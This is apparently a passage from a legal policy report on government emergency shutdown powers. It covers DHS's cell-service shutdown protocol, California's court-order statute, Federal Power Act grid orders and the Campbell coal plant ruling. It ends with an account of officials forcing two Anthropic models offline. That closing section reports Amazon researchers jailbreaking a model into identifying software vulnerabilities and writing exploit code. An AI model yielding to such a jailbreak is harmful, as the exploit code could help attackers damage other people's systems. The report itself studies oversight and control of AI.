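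In November 2013, federal trial judge Boasberg (2013) rejected both exemptions in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*. The judge reasoned that an investigation takes place during or after a crime, while SOP 303 is meant to prevent one. DHS argued late in the case that stopping an explosion preserves evidence, but Boasberg found that no ordinary English speaker would call SOP 303 a way of gathering evidence.

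Judge Boasberg held that 7(F) required DHS to identify the people at risk with some specificity, and that "anyone near an unexploded bomb" was too broad because it could mean anyone in the country. He followed a 2008 decision in which another appeals court refused to let the Pentagon withhold photographs of detainee abuse merely because their release might endanger someone somewhere in Iraq or Afghanistan.

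Boasberg ordered DHS to hand over the document with only personal details removed, but stayed the order so the government could appeal. He stressed that he was not deciding whether release was in the national interest. DHS could still classify the document or ask Congress for a new exemption.

DHS appealed instead, and in February 2015 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the ruling. Rogers wrote for the court that "any individual" is not limited to people who can be identified in advance, because Congress could have written "any specifically identified individual" and did not. Nobody can know in advance who will be walking past a bomb, so requiring DHS to identify those people would leave them unprotected. The court also gave weight to the government's judgment about national security. It accepted that classifying the document would be impractical because DHS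 had to share it with state officials and phone companies.

The opinion states that the London bombers used cell phones to set off their explosives. This is wrong. The four attackers were suicide bombers who carried the bombs themselves, and cutting phone service would probably not have stopped them. The attack that prompted SOP 303 was therefore a poor example of what a shutdown can prevent, but the error doesn't undermine the legal reasoning, since other bombers could use phones as triggers.

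DHS's case for secrecy was strongest for the verification methods, which an impostor could use directly. It was weaker for the standards for deciding when a shutdown is justified, because the public would need them to judge whether officials had misused the power. DHS argued that attackers could also exploit information about when it uses shutdowns. Without distinguishing between the two, the appeals court held that DHS could withhold "much, if not all" of the document and sent the case back for Boasberg to decide whether any parts could be separated and released.

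DHS released a second version with fewer redactions in July 2015. The judge privately compared it with a complete copy and ruled that DHS could withhold the rest. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016. That July, the judge ruled on legal fees in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), writing that DHS had redacted so much that EPIC could not be said to have triumphed. EPIC had asked for about $107,000 and received about $20,000.

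The case was only about disclosure, so no court decided whether a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful. Rogers's only comment on how long a shutdown might last was that the coordinating center "is presumed to be aware of the need to restore service promptly".

### California requires a judge

California put its standards into a public statute. In February 2012 a state senator introduced a bill to require a magistrate's order before any shutdown, and the state later enacted section 7908 of its Public Utilities Code. It is an example of prior court approval that drafters of an AI law could borrow. As published by the California Legislature, the section had these main parts:

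| Clause | What section 7908 provided |
|---|---|
| Who had to comply | State and local government bodies, including transit districts, and phone companies acting at their request |
| Services covered | Services that connect to the public telephone network and must offer 911 |
| Prior approval | A judicial officer had to sign an order before the interruption began |
| First finding | Probable cause that someone was using or would use the service for an unlawful purpose |
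| Second finding | Serious, direct and immediate danger to public safety, health or welfare unless the government acted at once |
| Third finding | Narrow tailoring, to avoid infringing free speech or other rights |
| Scope of the order | A clear description of the customer, cell sector, central office or area affected, with no more interference than necessary |
| Duration | Only as long as reasonably necessary, with a process for telling the company at once when to stop |
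| Emergency exception | Immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, no time to get an order first, and the same grounds that a court order would need |
| Deadline afterward | An application to a court without delay and within six hours, or within 24 hours at the latest if six was impossible |
| Protection for companies | A complete defense against lawsuits if they relied in good faith on an order or a signed emergency statement |
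| Expiry | January 1, 2020, unless the legislature extended it |

An agency that used the emergency exception had to give the phone company a signed statement describing the emergency and the service it wanted interrupted. If it did not apply to the court within six hours, it had to send the court a copy of that statement by then and later explain the delay under penalty of perjury. It also had to post a conspicuous notice of its court application on its website, unless the emergency justified withholding the notice.

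BART would have struggled to meet these conditions in August 2011. It knew about the protest in advance, so it could hardly have claimed there was no time to find a judge. Overcrowding might have counted as an immediate danger of serious injury, but BART would have needed evidence for that. It would also have had to explain why everyone in four stations needed to lose service.

The six-hour deadline was less helpful. BART's cutoff lasted three hours, so under the emergency exception it could have ended before the agency had to apply to a court. The deadline also applied only to filing, and section 7908 set no time limit for the judge's decision.

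The California Law Revision Commission, a state body that proposes legal reforms, published a request for comments titled *Government Interruption of Communication Service* (2015). It said the most significant gap was the lack of guaranteed court review after an interruption. The Commission also wanted the law to cover every type of communication service and to fit better with SOP 303.

The California Legislature's *Government interruption of communications* (2017) replaced section 7908 two years before it was due to expire. The new law kept the requirement for a prior court order, the emergency exception and both deadlines, but dropped the expiry date. A judge must now also find that people would still have "ample alternative means of communication", which would be hard to show for an underground platform where every phone has lost service. The agency applying must swear that it has considered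 the practical disadvantages, including any disruption of emergency calls.

People who lose service can now ask a court to restore it and to examine the reasons for the cutoff. In a three-hour shutdown, an order to restore service will usually come too late, but the court's review could still establish whether the agency broke the law.

The legislature did not adopt every suggestion. The law still covers only services that connect to the telephone network and must offer 911. It also exempts interruptions that result from a search warrant. Government Technology's *Advocacy Groups Ask State Commission to Modify Law for Restricting Communication Services* reported that the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected to such an exception in the commission's draft.

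No California agency is publicly known to have shut down an area's service under either law. This could be because the requirements deter officials or because few emergencies have called for a shutdown.

California's rules apply only to state and local government, and no state could extend them to federal agencies. DHS could therefore still begin a shutdown under SOP 303 without asking a California judge. When a state or local agency wants to cut off everyone in an area, its court order or emergency statement goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services under the 2017 law. That office may then ask the federal government to authorize and carry out the shutdown.

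## How do the federal grid emergency powers work?

Two sections of the Federal Power Act let the Energy Secretary give orders to private power companies in an emergency. Section 202(c) dates from 1935, and officials have used it dozens of times, nearly always to keep electricity flowing. Congress added Section 215A in 2015 for attacks on the grid and severe solar storms, and there is no public record of anyone using it. Neither has served as an off switch, but their history helps show who pays for an emergency order and what happens when obeying the order means breaking another law.

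### What Section 202(c) allows

Section 202(c) applies during any war in which the United States is engaged, and whenever the Secretary determines that an emergency exists. The U.S. Code lists the possible causes: a sudden rise in demand for electricity, a shortage of electricity, a shortage of facilities to generate or transmit it, a shortage of fuel or water for power plants, "or other causes". All of these describe a grid that cannot supply enough power, except "other causes", which has no stated limit.

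The Secretary may then order temporary connections between power systems, and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity will "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The Secretary can do this on request or unprompted, and "with or without notice, hearing, or report", so a plant owner might first hear of an order on the day it takes effect.

The companies affected are expected to agree on payment among themselves. If they cannot, the government may set just and reasonable terms after a hearing. That hearing can come after the order takes effect, so a utility told to send power to its neighbor in July might not learn the price until October. The section provides no federal money, so the companies and, in most cases, their customers pay.

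Under Section 202(c), the Secretary may issue orders only about supply. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless reads the section as giving broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the grid operates (*Federal Power Act*, updated October 2026). But among the orders on the Energy Department's website, which go back to 2000, it found none that told a generator to cut its output or stop. Similarly, when federal regulators wanted people in the Southeast to use less electricity in June 1941, they issued a recommendation rather than a command, according to the list of orders in *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026).

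### What counts as an emergency

The idea for Section 202(c) came from the First World War. Arms factories used up all the electricity around Niagara Falls and Pittsburgh while capacity elsewhere sat idle, because few electric systems were connected. An Army colonel, Charles Keller, documented this after the war. In 1935 a Senate committee described the new section as a temporary power to prevent a repeat, and mentioned droughts as another possible cause of shortages. *The President and the Power Grid* recounts that the Federal Power Commission, the regulator that first held the power, used it 22 times during the Second World War. It issued ten of those orders on one day in June 1941, mostly to make neighboring utilities connect their lines.

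Congress moved the power to the new Department of Energy in 1977. The following year a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's earlier refusal to use Section 202(c) against the effects of the Arab oil embargo. The court reasoned that dependence on foreign oil was a continuing problem, while the section dealt with temporary ones.

The department's rules, issued in 1981, define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". The cause can be bad weather, a breakdown, a jump in demand, a lack of fuel, or a regulator's ban on using a power plant. The department added that a utility could rely on the rules for help during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself".

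These limits are weaker than they look. The appeals court upheld an agency's decision not to act, which is easier for a court than ordering an official to stop, and an agency can rewrite its own rules. *Energy Emergencies vs. Manufactured Crises* (Peskoe and Jacobs, 2019) argued that US energy emergency laws are narrow because Congress had specific threats in mind. The history of Section 202(c) supports this reading, but the phrase "or other causes" in its text does not.

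### The Potomac River plant

An emergency order can conflict with pollution law, as one did at a power plant in Alexandria, Virginia, just downriver from central Washington. On August 24, 2005, the Mirant Corporation shut down its Potomac River plant after its own modeling indicated that the plant was pushing air pollution above federal limits. The same day, the commission that regulates utilities in the District of Columbia asked the Energy Department to order the plant back on, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2006).

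The department could have acted at once but investigated for almost four months. It found a "reasonable possibility" of a blackout in central Washington, and on December 20 it ordered Mirant to run the plant. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act section 202(c)* (2012) describes these events.

To protect both the power supply and air quality, the order required Mirant to run the plant if one or both of the area's transmission lines failed unexpectedly. The rest of the time, according to the Department of Energy's announcement of the order, Mirant had to keep the plant as ready to run as it could without exceeding air quality standards. Mirant proposed two ways of doing this, and in January 2006 the department told it to use one of them temporarily.

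The Energy Department's *Order No. 202-06-1* records that Virginia's environmental agency and the City of Alexandria both asked the department to reconsider. The Riverkeepers, who campaign against river pollution, objected that the plant had emitted pollutants at three to eighteen times the levels in the federal standards. In June 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency issued its own compliance order under the Clean Air Act, so Mirant answered to two federal agencies with different aims. The Energy Department extended its order, then replaced it with a similar one that expired on July 1, 2007, more than 18 months after the first order.

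Years later, in late 2011, one of the company's lawyers, Debra Raggio, told federal energy regulators about the conflict. Maize (2011), in *Where Lights and Lungs Meet*, described her account as a "regulatory Catch-22". A company risked criminal penalties if it ignored the Energy Department but could violate pollution law if it obeyed.

### What Congress changed in 2015

Congress dealt with this conflict in December 2015, in a law mainly about roads and transport. The law added four paragraphs to Section 202(c) that apply when an order may conflict with a federal, state or local environmental rule.

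A company that has to break an environmental rule to comply with an emergency order is not considered in violation of that rule, and nobody can prosecute or sue it under the rule. The protection remains even if a court later strikes down the order, so the company can obey without first having to judge whether the order is lawful.

The other changes limit the Secretary. The order cannot require a plant to run outside the hours needed to meet the emergency. It must follow environmental rules as far as practicable and minimize harm. It lasts at most 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must first consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule. That agency can propose conditions, which the public can see. The Secretary may reject a condition that would stop the order from working, but must publicly explain why.

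This solves the company's problem by putting the power supply first, but people living near the plant breathe the extra pollution and can no longer sue the company over it. Congress also set no maximum on how many times a 90-day order can be renewed. The 90-day limit does not cover orders that break no environmental rule, so those have no fixed end date.

Rolsma (2025), in *The New Reliability Override*, argues that the amendment changed the purpose of Section 202(c). Regulators had once used it to make reluctant utilities cooperate. Under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, grid operators facing blackouts used it to run plants above their pollution limits. Klass and Owen's list supports this, since 11 of the 12 orders issued from 2017 to 2024 allowed plants to exceed or ignore such limits. Congress wrote a clause to protect companies from conflicting orders, and that protection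 became a reason to request a Section 202(c) order. An AI law that shielded developers who obey a shutdown order could likewise give a developer a reason to seek one if it wanted to get out of its contracts.

### How often officials used it before 2025

The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 29 uses before 2000, all but seven connected with the Second World War. From 2000 through 2024, its table shows 16 events that led to orders. Ten were hurricanes, heat waves or winter storms. The others included the California energy crisis of 2000 and the Northeast blackout of 2003.

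Most of the recent orders were short. In September 2023, during a heat wave in Texas, the department let 17 generating units exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. Of the 18 orders from this period in Klass and Owen's list, half ended within about a week and all but two within 90 days. These figures somewhat understate the total duration, because the department extended the California and Northeast orders into the following year.

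The two long exceptions were the Potomac River case, which lasted 558 days, and the case of two coal-fired units in Virginia, which had to stay available during construction of a new transmission line and were under orders for 630 days. At 90 days per order, the Virginia case took at least seven consecutive orders. Renewal can become routine in cases like this because the solution is a construction project that takes years.

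The seven orders between the Second World War and 1977 lasted even longer. Only one ended within a year, one in the Pacific Northwest ran for eight years, and two had no end date. These durations are hard to reconcile with Klass and Owen's argument that officials kept close to the section's limits until recently. But most of the seven allowed or required neighboring utilities to connect their systems, which is a much lighter burden than keeping an unwanted plant open or closing one that customers need.

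According to Klass and Owen, the department issued orders only on request until May 2025, when it began ordering retiring coal plants to stay open on its own initiative. Their list names no requester for the orders from 2000 to 2003, so the claim is harder to check for those years. In the later cases, the request almost always came from a utility or a grid operator, the organization that balances supply and demand across a region. Such a request is a useful check because it means someone with direct knowledge of the grid also sees a problem. But waiting for one was only a habit, since the section has always allowed the Secretary to act alone.

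### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Section 215A has a much narrower trigger. The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing, and the U.S. Code allows only certain causes:

- a malicious act using electronic communication, such as a cyberattack
- a malicious act using an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics
- a geomagnetic storm, which is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the sun
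- a direct physical attack on critical parts of the grid

The event must also have significant adverse effects on the grid's reliability, though the President can act when the danger is imminent, before any damage occurs. Even a severe heat wave does not qualify, and neither does an accidental software fault. The word "malicious" would be a poor fit for AI, because a system can cause harm that nobody intended.

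Once the President has acted, the Secretary may order any emergency measures they judge necessary to protect or restore critical parts of the grid. This power is broader than the list of permitted actions in Section 202(c). It appears to cover load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the whole grid from failing. The Secretary can issue orders to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, or to the bodies that enforce reliability standards.

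Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the industry, other federal agencies and the governments of Canada and Mexico, but only as far as the urgency allows. The President must promptly notify the responsible committees of Congress and justify the decision. An order expires after 15 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 15 days at a time, but for each renewal the President must issue a new written determination that the emergency continues or that the measure is still required. The second ground lets an order outlast the attack, which makes sense if damaged equipment still needs protection. As with Section 202(c), Congress set no maximum number of renewals.

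Congress was also more specific about who pays. If a company spends a substantial amount to comply and cannot recover it through its normal prices, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must set up another way for the company to recover it. The company has to show that it spent the money prudently. If the order protects the power supply of a critical defense site, the site's owner or operator pays the full extra cost.

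A company that follows an order is not liable for breaking the Federal Power Act or reliability standards as a result, and it gets the same environmental protection as under Section 202(c). It loses this protection if it is grossly negligent. Neither section expressly protects it from other claims, such as a lawsuit by a factory that lost power.

### The 2018 procedures

Congress gave the Energy Department 180 days to write procedures for these orders. The department took more than two years and published them in the Federal Register (2018). After the President declares an emergency, an internal council led by the Deputy Secretary meets to collect information and recommend measures. The Secretary then issues the order. The Secretary may skip any of these steps if the emergency calls for it.

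In response to companies' comments on the draft, the department added state agencies and nuclear regulators to the list of those it would try to consult. It also invited companies to seek immediate clarification if an order is unclear or conflicts with what the grid can technically do. The order stays in effect while a request is pending unless the Secretary suspends it.

The department conceded little on other points. Commenters asked what "emergency measures" meant, but the final definition only repeats that they are whatever the Secretary judges necessary. One commenter wanted a council of industry leaders to vet each order first, which the department refused because it wanted to stay flexible. A company can petition to end an order early, but must show both that the emergency is over and that the company has done enough of what the order required.

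The department expected to issue such orders "rarely". No President is publicly known to have declared a grid security emergency, so the 15-day limit and the cost rules have never been tested in practice. A presidential emergency over foreign-made grid equipment relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the National Emergencies Act, as King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System* describes.

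### The two powers compared

| Part | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, or an emergency from a listed shortage, a jump in demand or "other causes" | An attack or solar storm from a closed list, under way or imminent, with significant effects on reliability |
| Decision-maker | The Energy Secretary | The President declares the emergency; the Energy Secretary issues orders |
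| Permitted actions | Temporary connections, generation, delivery, interchange and transmission | Any measure the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore critical parts of the grid |
| Process for those affected | No notice or hearing required first; rehearing and court review afterward | The same, plus requests for clarification or early termination |
| Duration | "Temporary"; 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental rules | 15 days, renewable only with a new presidential determination |
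| Cost | Companies agree on terms, or the government sets them | Companies recover prudent costs through FERC; defense sites pay for their own protection |
| Outside oversight | Public environmental conditions on renewal; no duty to notify Congress | Prompt notice to Congress, with reasons |

Critics have concentrated on Section 202(c), the power that officials use. Klass and Owen fault it for letting the Secretary act without taking public comment or weighing the cost, which they think invites impulsive and political decisions. They would still keep it for sudden crises that nobody could have planned for. R Street's *The DOE’s Generator Retirement Policy Needs Guardrails* also accepts the power's traditional use, citing the 20 orders issued around a winter storm in January 2026, none of which lasted more than 20 days.

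Two bills in Congress would write parts of that tradition into law. According to the Congressional Research Service, one would let the department delay a plant's retirement only when the grid operator asks and nothing else would meet the emergency. The other would end every order after 90 days, whether or not it conflicts with environmental rules, and make the cost of complying public.

Section 215A has drawn less criticism, probably because nobody has had to obey an order under it. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, a 2018 report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, welcomed it for making new ways of defending the grid possible, while describing the Secretary's authorities as "vast". Section 215A has a narrower trigger and a shorter time limit than Section 202(c), but once the President has declared an emergency, it gives the Secretary more freedom over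 what to order.

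## What did the courts say about the Campbell power plant orders?

In May 2025 the Energy Department began using Section 202(c) to stop power companies from closing old plants. On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit struck down the first of these orders, which covered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. That order had expired more than a year earlier, and the plant was still running under a later one.

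### How the orders spread

The Campbell plant is near Lake Michigan and has three units, the oldest from 1962. IEEFA, an energy research institute, puts its capacity at 1,401 megawatts, while the Free Beacon gives roughly 1,450, enough for about a million residents. The owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant. MISO, the grid operator for a 15-state region, approved the closure in March 2022, and Michigan's utility regulator also approved it.

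The plant was due to close on May 31, 2025. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available for 90 days. His order declared an emergency in the Midwest because of a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities and "other causes". Wright issued a new order each time the last one was about to expire, making six in total by August 2026.

Wright issued similar orders for plants in other states. The second plant, in Pennsylvania, burns gas and oil. In December 2025 he added four coal plants, one in Washington state, one in Colorado and two in Indiana. In June 2026 he added one in Florida, bringing the total to seven plants in six states. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that a grid operator had asked for any of these orders. The operators in Michigan and Pennsylvania had approved the closures without identifying a risk to reliability,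 though Pennsylvania's operator publicly supported the order there after Wright issued it.

The orders also served a wider policy. In April 2025 President Trump had told the department to identify power plants critical to the grid and to use Section 202(c), among other laws, to keep them from closing.

### What it cost to keep Campbell open

Consumers Energy is trying to recover its costs from customers in 11 states, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump administration illegally extends costly Michigan coal plant*. The fund is one of the groups suing over the orders.

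Estimates of the cost differ widely. The chair of Michigan's utility regulator initially warned that even 90 days could cost close to $100 million, because the company had spent four years winding down its investment in the plant (Environmental Defense Fund's *Public Advocacy Groups Take Trump Administration to Court*). That was probably too high. *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (Earthjustice, 2026), a press release from lawyers for some of the challengers, estimated from the company's financial filings that the cost was $642,000 a day, or $248 million by June 2026. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that the company had spent more than $300 million by November.

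The company's lawyer gave the court a much lower figure in May 2026, a net cost of $43 million so far, according to Canary Media. Net cost normally subtracts what a plant earns by selling electricity, which may explain part of the gap.

Phillip Graeter of Energy Ventures Analysis, a consulting firm, thinks the orders saved customers money. He told the Free Beacon that the plant was not losing $29 million a month, and that without it the grid would have had to use a more expensive unit. Earthjustice's daily figure works out to about $19 million a month, so he may be right about the size of the loss. But if another unit was available, the region could have managed without Campbell at a higher price, so his argument supports the plant's economics more than the claim of an emergency.

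### What each side meant by "emergency"

The department's best argument was that if officials had to wait until blackouts began, it would be too late to use the plant, according to the summary in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*. Demand for electricity in the Midwest is growing because of data centers, electric vehicles and new factories, while wind and solar power are replacing plants that can run on command. The government said closing Campbell would probably leave the region with less capacity overall.

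In its brief, the department wrote that an emergency "does not require imminence or an unexpected development", according to Utility Dive. This seems to conflict with the department's own 1981 rules, which use the word "unexpected".

The government's lawyer went further in court on May 15, 2026, arguing that the Secretary had "sole discretion" to decide how much risk of a shortage was too much, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), an essay critical of the orders. Judges have no training in running a grid, but if the Secretary alone decides how much risk is tolerable, a court could never reject an order because the risk was too small.

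The department later cited its own July 2025 national forecast as evidence of the danger. In the forecast's worse case, the number of hours each year in which demand exceeds supply rises from about 8 to 817 by 2030. In a May 2026 statement that Electric Energy Online (2026) republished, the department used this increase to warn that outages could increase 100 times. The forecast is weaker evidence than that warning suggests. The department itself cautions in the forecast that grid operators would not let demand exceed supply in this way. In the other case, where no plants close, the figure still reaches about 270 hours, so keeping old plants open would not solve the problem. A national forecast for 2030 also does little to show whether Michigan faced an emergency in the summer of 2025.

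The challengers were Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and nine environmental and public interest groups. They argued that an emergency means "sudden, unexpected, imminent conditions requiring an immediate response", and that the Secretary may act only when no alternative is available. They said a slow change in the mix of power plants might be a real problem, but other regulators handle it through long-range planning. The groups, which call themselves the Public Interest Organizations in these cases, cited the D.C. Circuit's own 1978 oil embargo decision in their objection to the Florida order.

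A strict rule of imminence has a weakness too, because the Secretary might have to let a plant close even when the evidence showed that people would need it the next winter. Officials can sometimes see a shortage coming months ahead, and an owner who has let a plant's workers go and stopped buying coal cannot restart it in a week.

### How the court reasoned

In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), all three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel ruled against the department. Judge Pillard's opinion for the court interpreted Section 202(c) in three steps.

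Pillard began with the section's text and concluded that it limits the emergency power to "an identified risk of a substantial energy supply shortfall that calls for immediate action".

The court next considered the structure of the law. Section 202(a) helps utilities and states plan together voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets federal regulators order a power company to connect with others and sell them electricity, but only when a state or utility asks. Because Section 202(c) comes after these two milder options, the court inferred that Congress meant it as essentially the last resort.

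The court also relied on history. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants open and close, while the federal government has regulated wholesale sales and transmission between states. The court therefore treated a Section 202(c) order as a rare exception, for times when states, utilities and grid operators are "unable or unwilling to respond". It added that the government had until now used the power only for short crises, such as storms and wartime blackouts. But some orders from the mid-twentieth century lasted for years.

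The court held that the Department of Energy must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that the risk must call for immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". This standard falls between the two sides' positions. The department has to explain why it must act now and why nobody else can, but it does not have to wait for a blackout.

The May 2025 order failed this test. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the court found that the department had described "the mere possibility" of a shortfall without saying how severe or likely it would be, or when and where it might happen. Contrary to the government's argument, Michigan's regulator and MISO had approved the closure after finding that new sources would more than replace Campbell's output.

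The judges gave the department little deference on what the law means. Until 2024, federal courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so judges now have to decide for themselves which reading is best. The Campbell judges rejected the department's "sweeping conception" of its power, which would have let it choose the power plants it liked in any state. They warned that this reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

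The result differs from *Dakota Central*, the 1919 telephone case, where the statute left necessity entirely to the President. Section 202(c) also leaves the determination to an official, but it lists causes of an emergency, which a judge can compare with the facts. Its phrase "in its judgment" applies to the choice of measures rather than to whether an emergency exists.

The ruling sets no figure for how likely or how large a shortfall must be to justify an order. It also leaves room for an order where a state knowingly lets its supply run short. The judges did not decide who should pay for the months Campbell had already run, because that dispute is before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

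Part of this reasoning would apply to an AI shutdown law. A court could ask officials to specify the harm they fear, how likely it is and when they expect it. The last-resort argument would be harder to apply because it depends on the states' long-standing control of power plants, and no state regulator has a comparable role in AI. Congress would have to write a last-resort requirement into the law.

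### Why a 90-day order took 476 days to review

The Federal Power Act requires anyone challenging the Campbell order to ask the Department of Energy for a rehearing first. They can sue only after the department has refused or let the deadline to respond pass.

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2025 | Wright issues the first order | 0 |
| July 24, 2025 | Challengers file in the D.C. Circuit | 62 |
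| August 21, 2025 | The first order's 90 days end | 90 |
| September 8, 2025 | The department answers the objections in full | 108 |
| May 15, 2026 | The court hears argument | 357 |
| September 11, 2026 | The court rules | 476 |

The ruling therefore came after more than five order periods had passed. The longest delay was the 295 days between the filing and the argument, but a faster court would not have solved the problem, because only 28 days of the order remained by the time the challengers could file.

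Each renewal also drew new objections. The Department of Energy issued its second order on August 20, 2025, and received the first objections to it within three weeks. Its reply, *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), is dated January 21, 2026, about two months after the second order ended. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the department to suspend the fourth and fifth orders while it reconsidered them, and her filing on the fifth was more than 90 pages long.

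Courts normally dismiss a case about an order that is no longer in effect, because there is nothing left to decide. They make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning that they keep recurring but always end before a court can rule. Both sides asked the judges to apply this exception, and the judges went on to decide the case. That was sensible, because the department could otherwise have avoided review indefinitely by issuing one short order after another.

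The government also asked the court to leave the order in place if the evidence fell short, so that the department could gather more. Notice & Comment called this odd because the order had already expired, and thought the government wanted to protect the later orders. The court instead set aside the May 2025 order, but that did not close the plant, which was by then running under the sixth order.

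Consumers Energy could at least sell electricity while it waited for a ruling and ask regulators to let it recover its costs. A company forced to keep an AI model offline for 476 days would earn nothing from the model, and its customers would probably move to a competitor.

### What happened after the ruling

On October 26, 2026, the department asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the panel was wrong to make the Secretary defer to what states had done. West Virginia and 12 other states filed a supporting brief on November 3. They said the ruling limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The request still appeared to be pending in early December.

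So the states disagree. The opinion protects their control over power plants, but 13 of them would rather the department had more power. One possible reason is that the grid crosses state lines, so plant closures in one state can help cause a shortage in a neighboring state.

The department issued a seventh order for Campbell on November 13, nine weeks after losing in court. The ruling had struck down only the first order, but its reasoning casts doubt on any later order that rests on the same kind of evidence.

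In June 2026, Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) reported that the court had put all challenges to the other plants' orders on hold until it decided the Campbell petition. In one of these challenges, over the Pennsylvania plant, consumer and environmental advocates accuse the department of taking over planning that belongs to the states (Briseño, *DOE Accused Of Stretching Emergency Power For Pa. Plant*, 2026). Three groups have also asked the D.C. Circuit to review the Florida order (Environmental Defense Fund, *Petition for Review*).

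The Campbell precedent should help the challengers in these cases, since all seven orders blocked planned closures and none appears to have come from a grid operator's request. But the facts differ by region, and the department could still offer more specific evidence of a shortage than it did in Michigan. Environmental groups said in November that they were considering legal options against the seventh Campbell order. To take it to court, they would again have to ask the department for a rehearing first.

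## Can the US government already shut down an AI model?

In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two AI models offline worldwide in less than five hours. No law expressly allows officials to shut down AI. The department relied on export law, which lets it require a license before a company sends sensitive technology to foreigners. Many lawyers doubt that this law covers using an AI model over the internet, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

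### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to keep it from helping hackers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

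Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

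On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Some later accounts describe the 90 minutes as the time allowed to comply with the letter, but on this timeline the deadline had expired almost three hours before the letter arrived.

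Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic would need a license before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff and, for example, a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped that engineer from using the models. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in time.

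### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, Sacks said, so the administration reluctantly issued the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

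Lutnick's letter instead cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not mention the jailbreak, but the two reasons are compatible, since a foreign spy agency could use a jailbreak too.

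The government's distrust also began before Fable 5. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before the June launch, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

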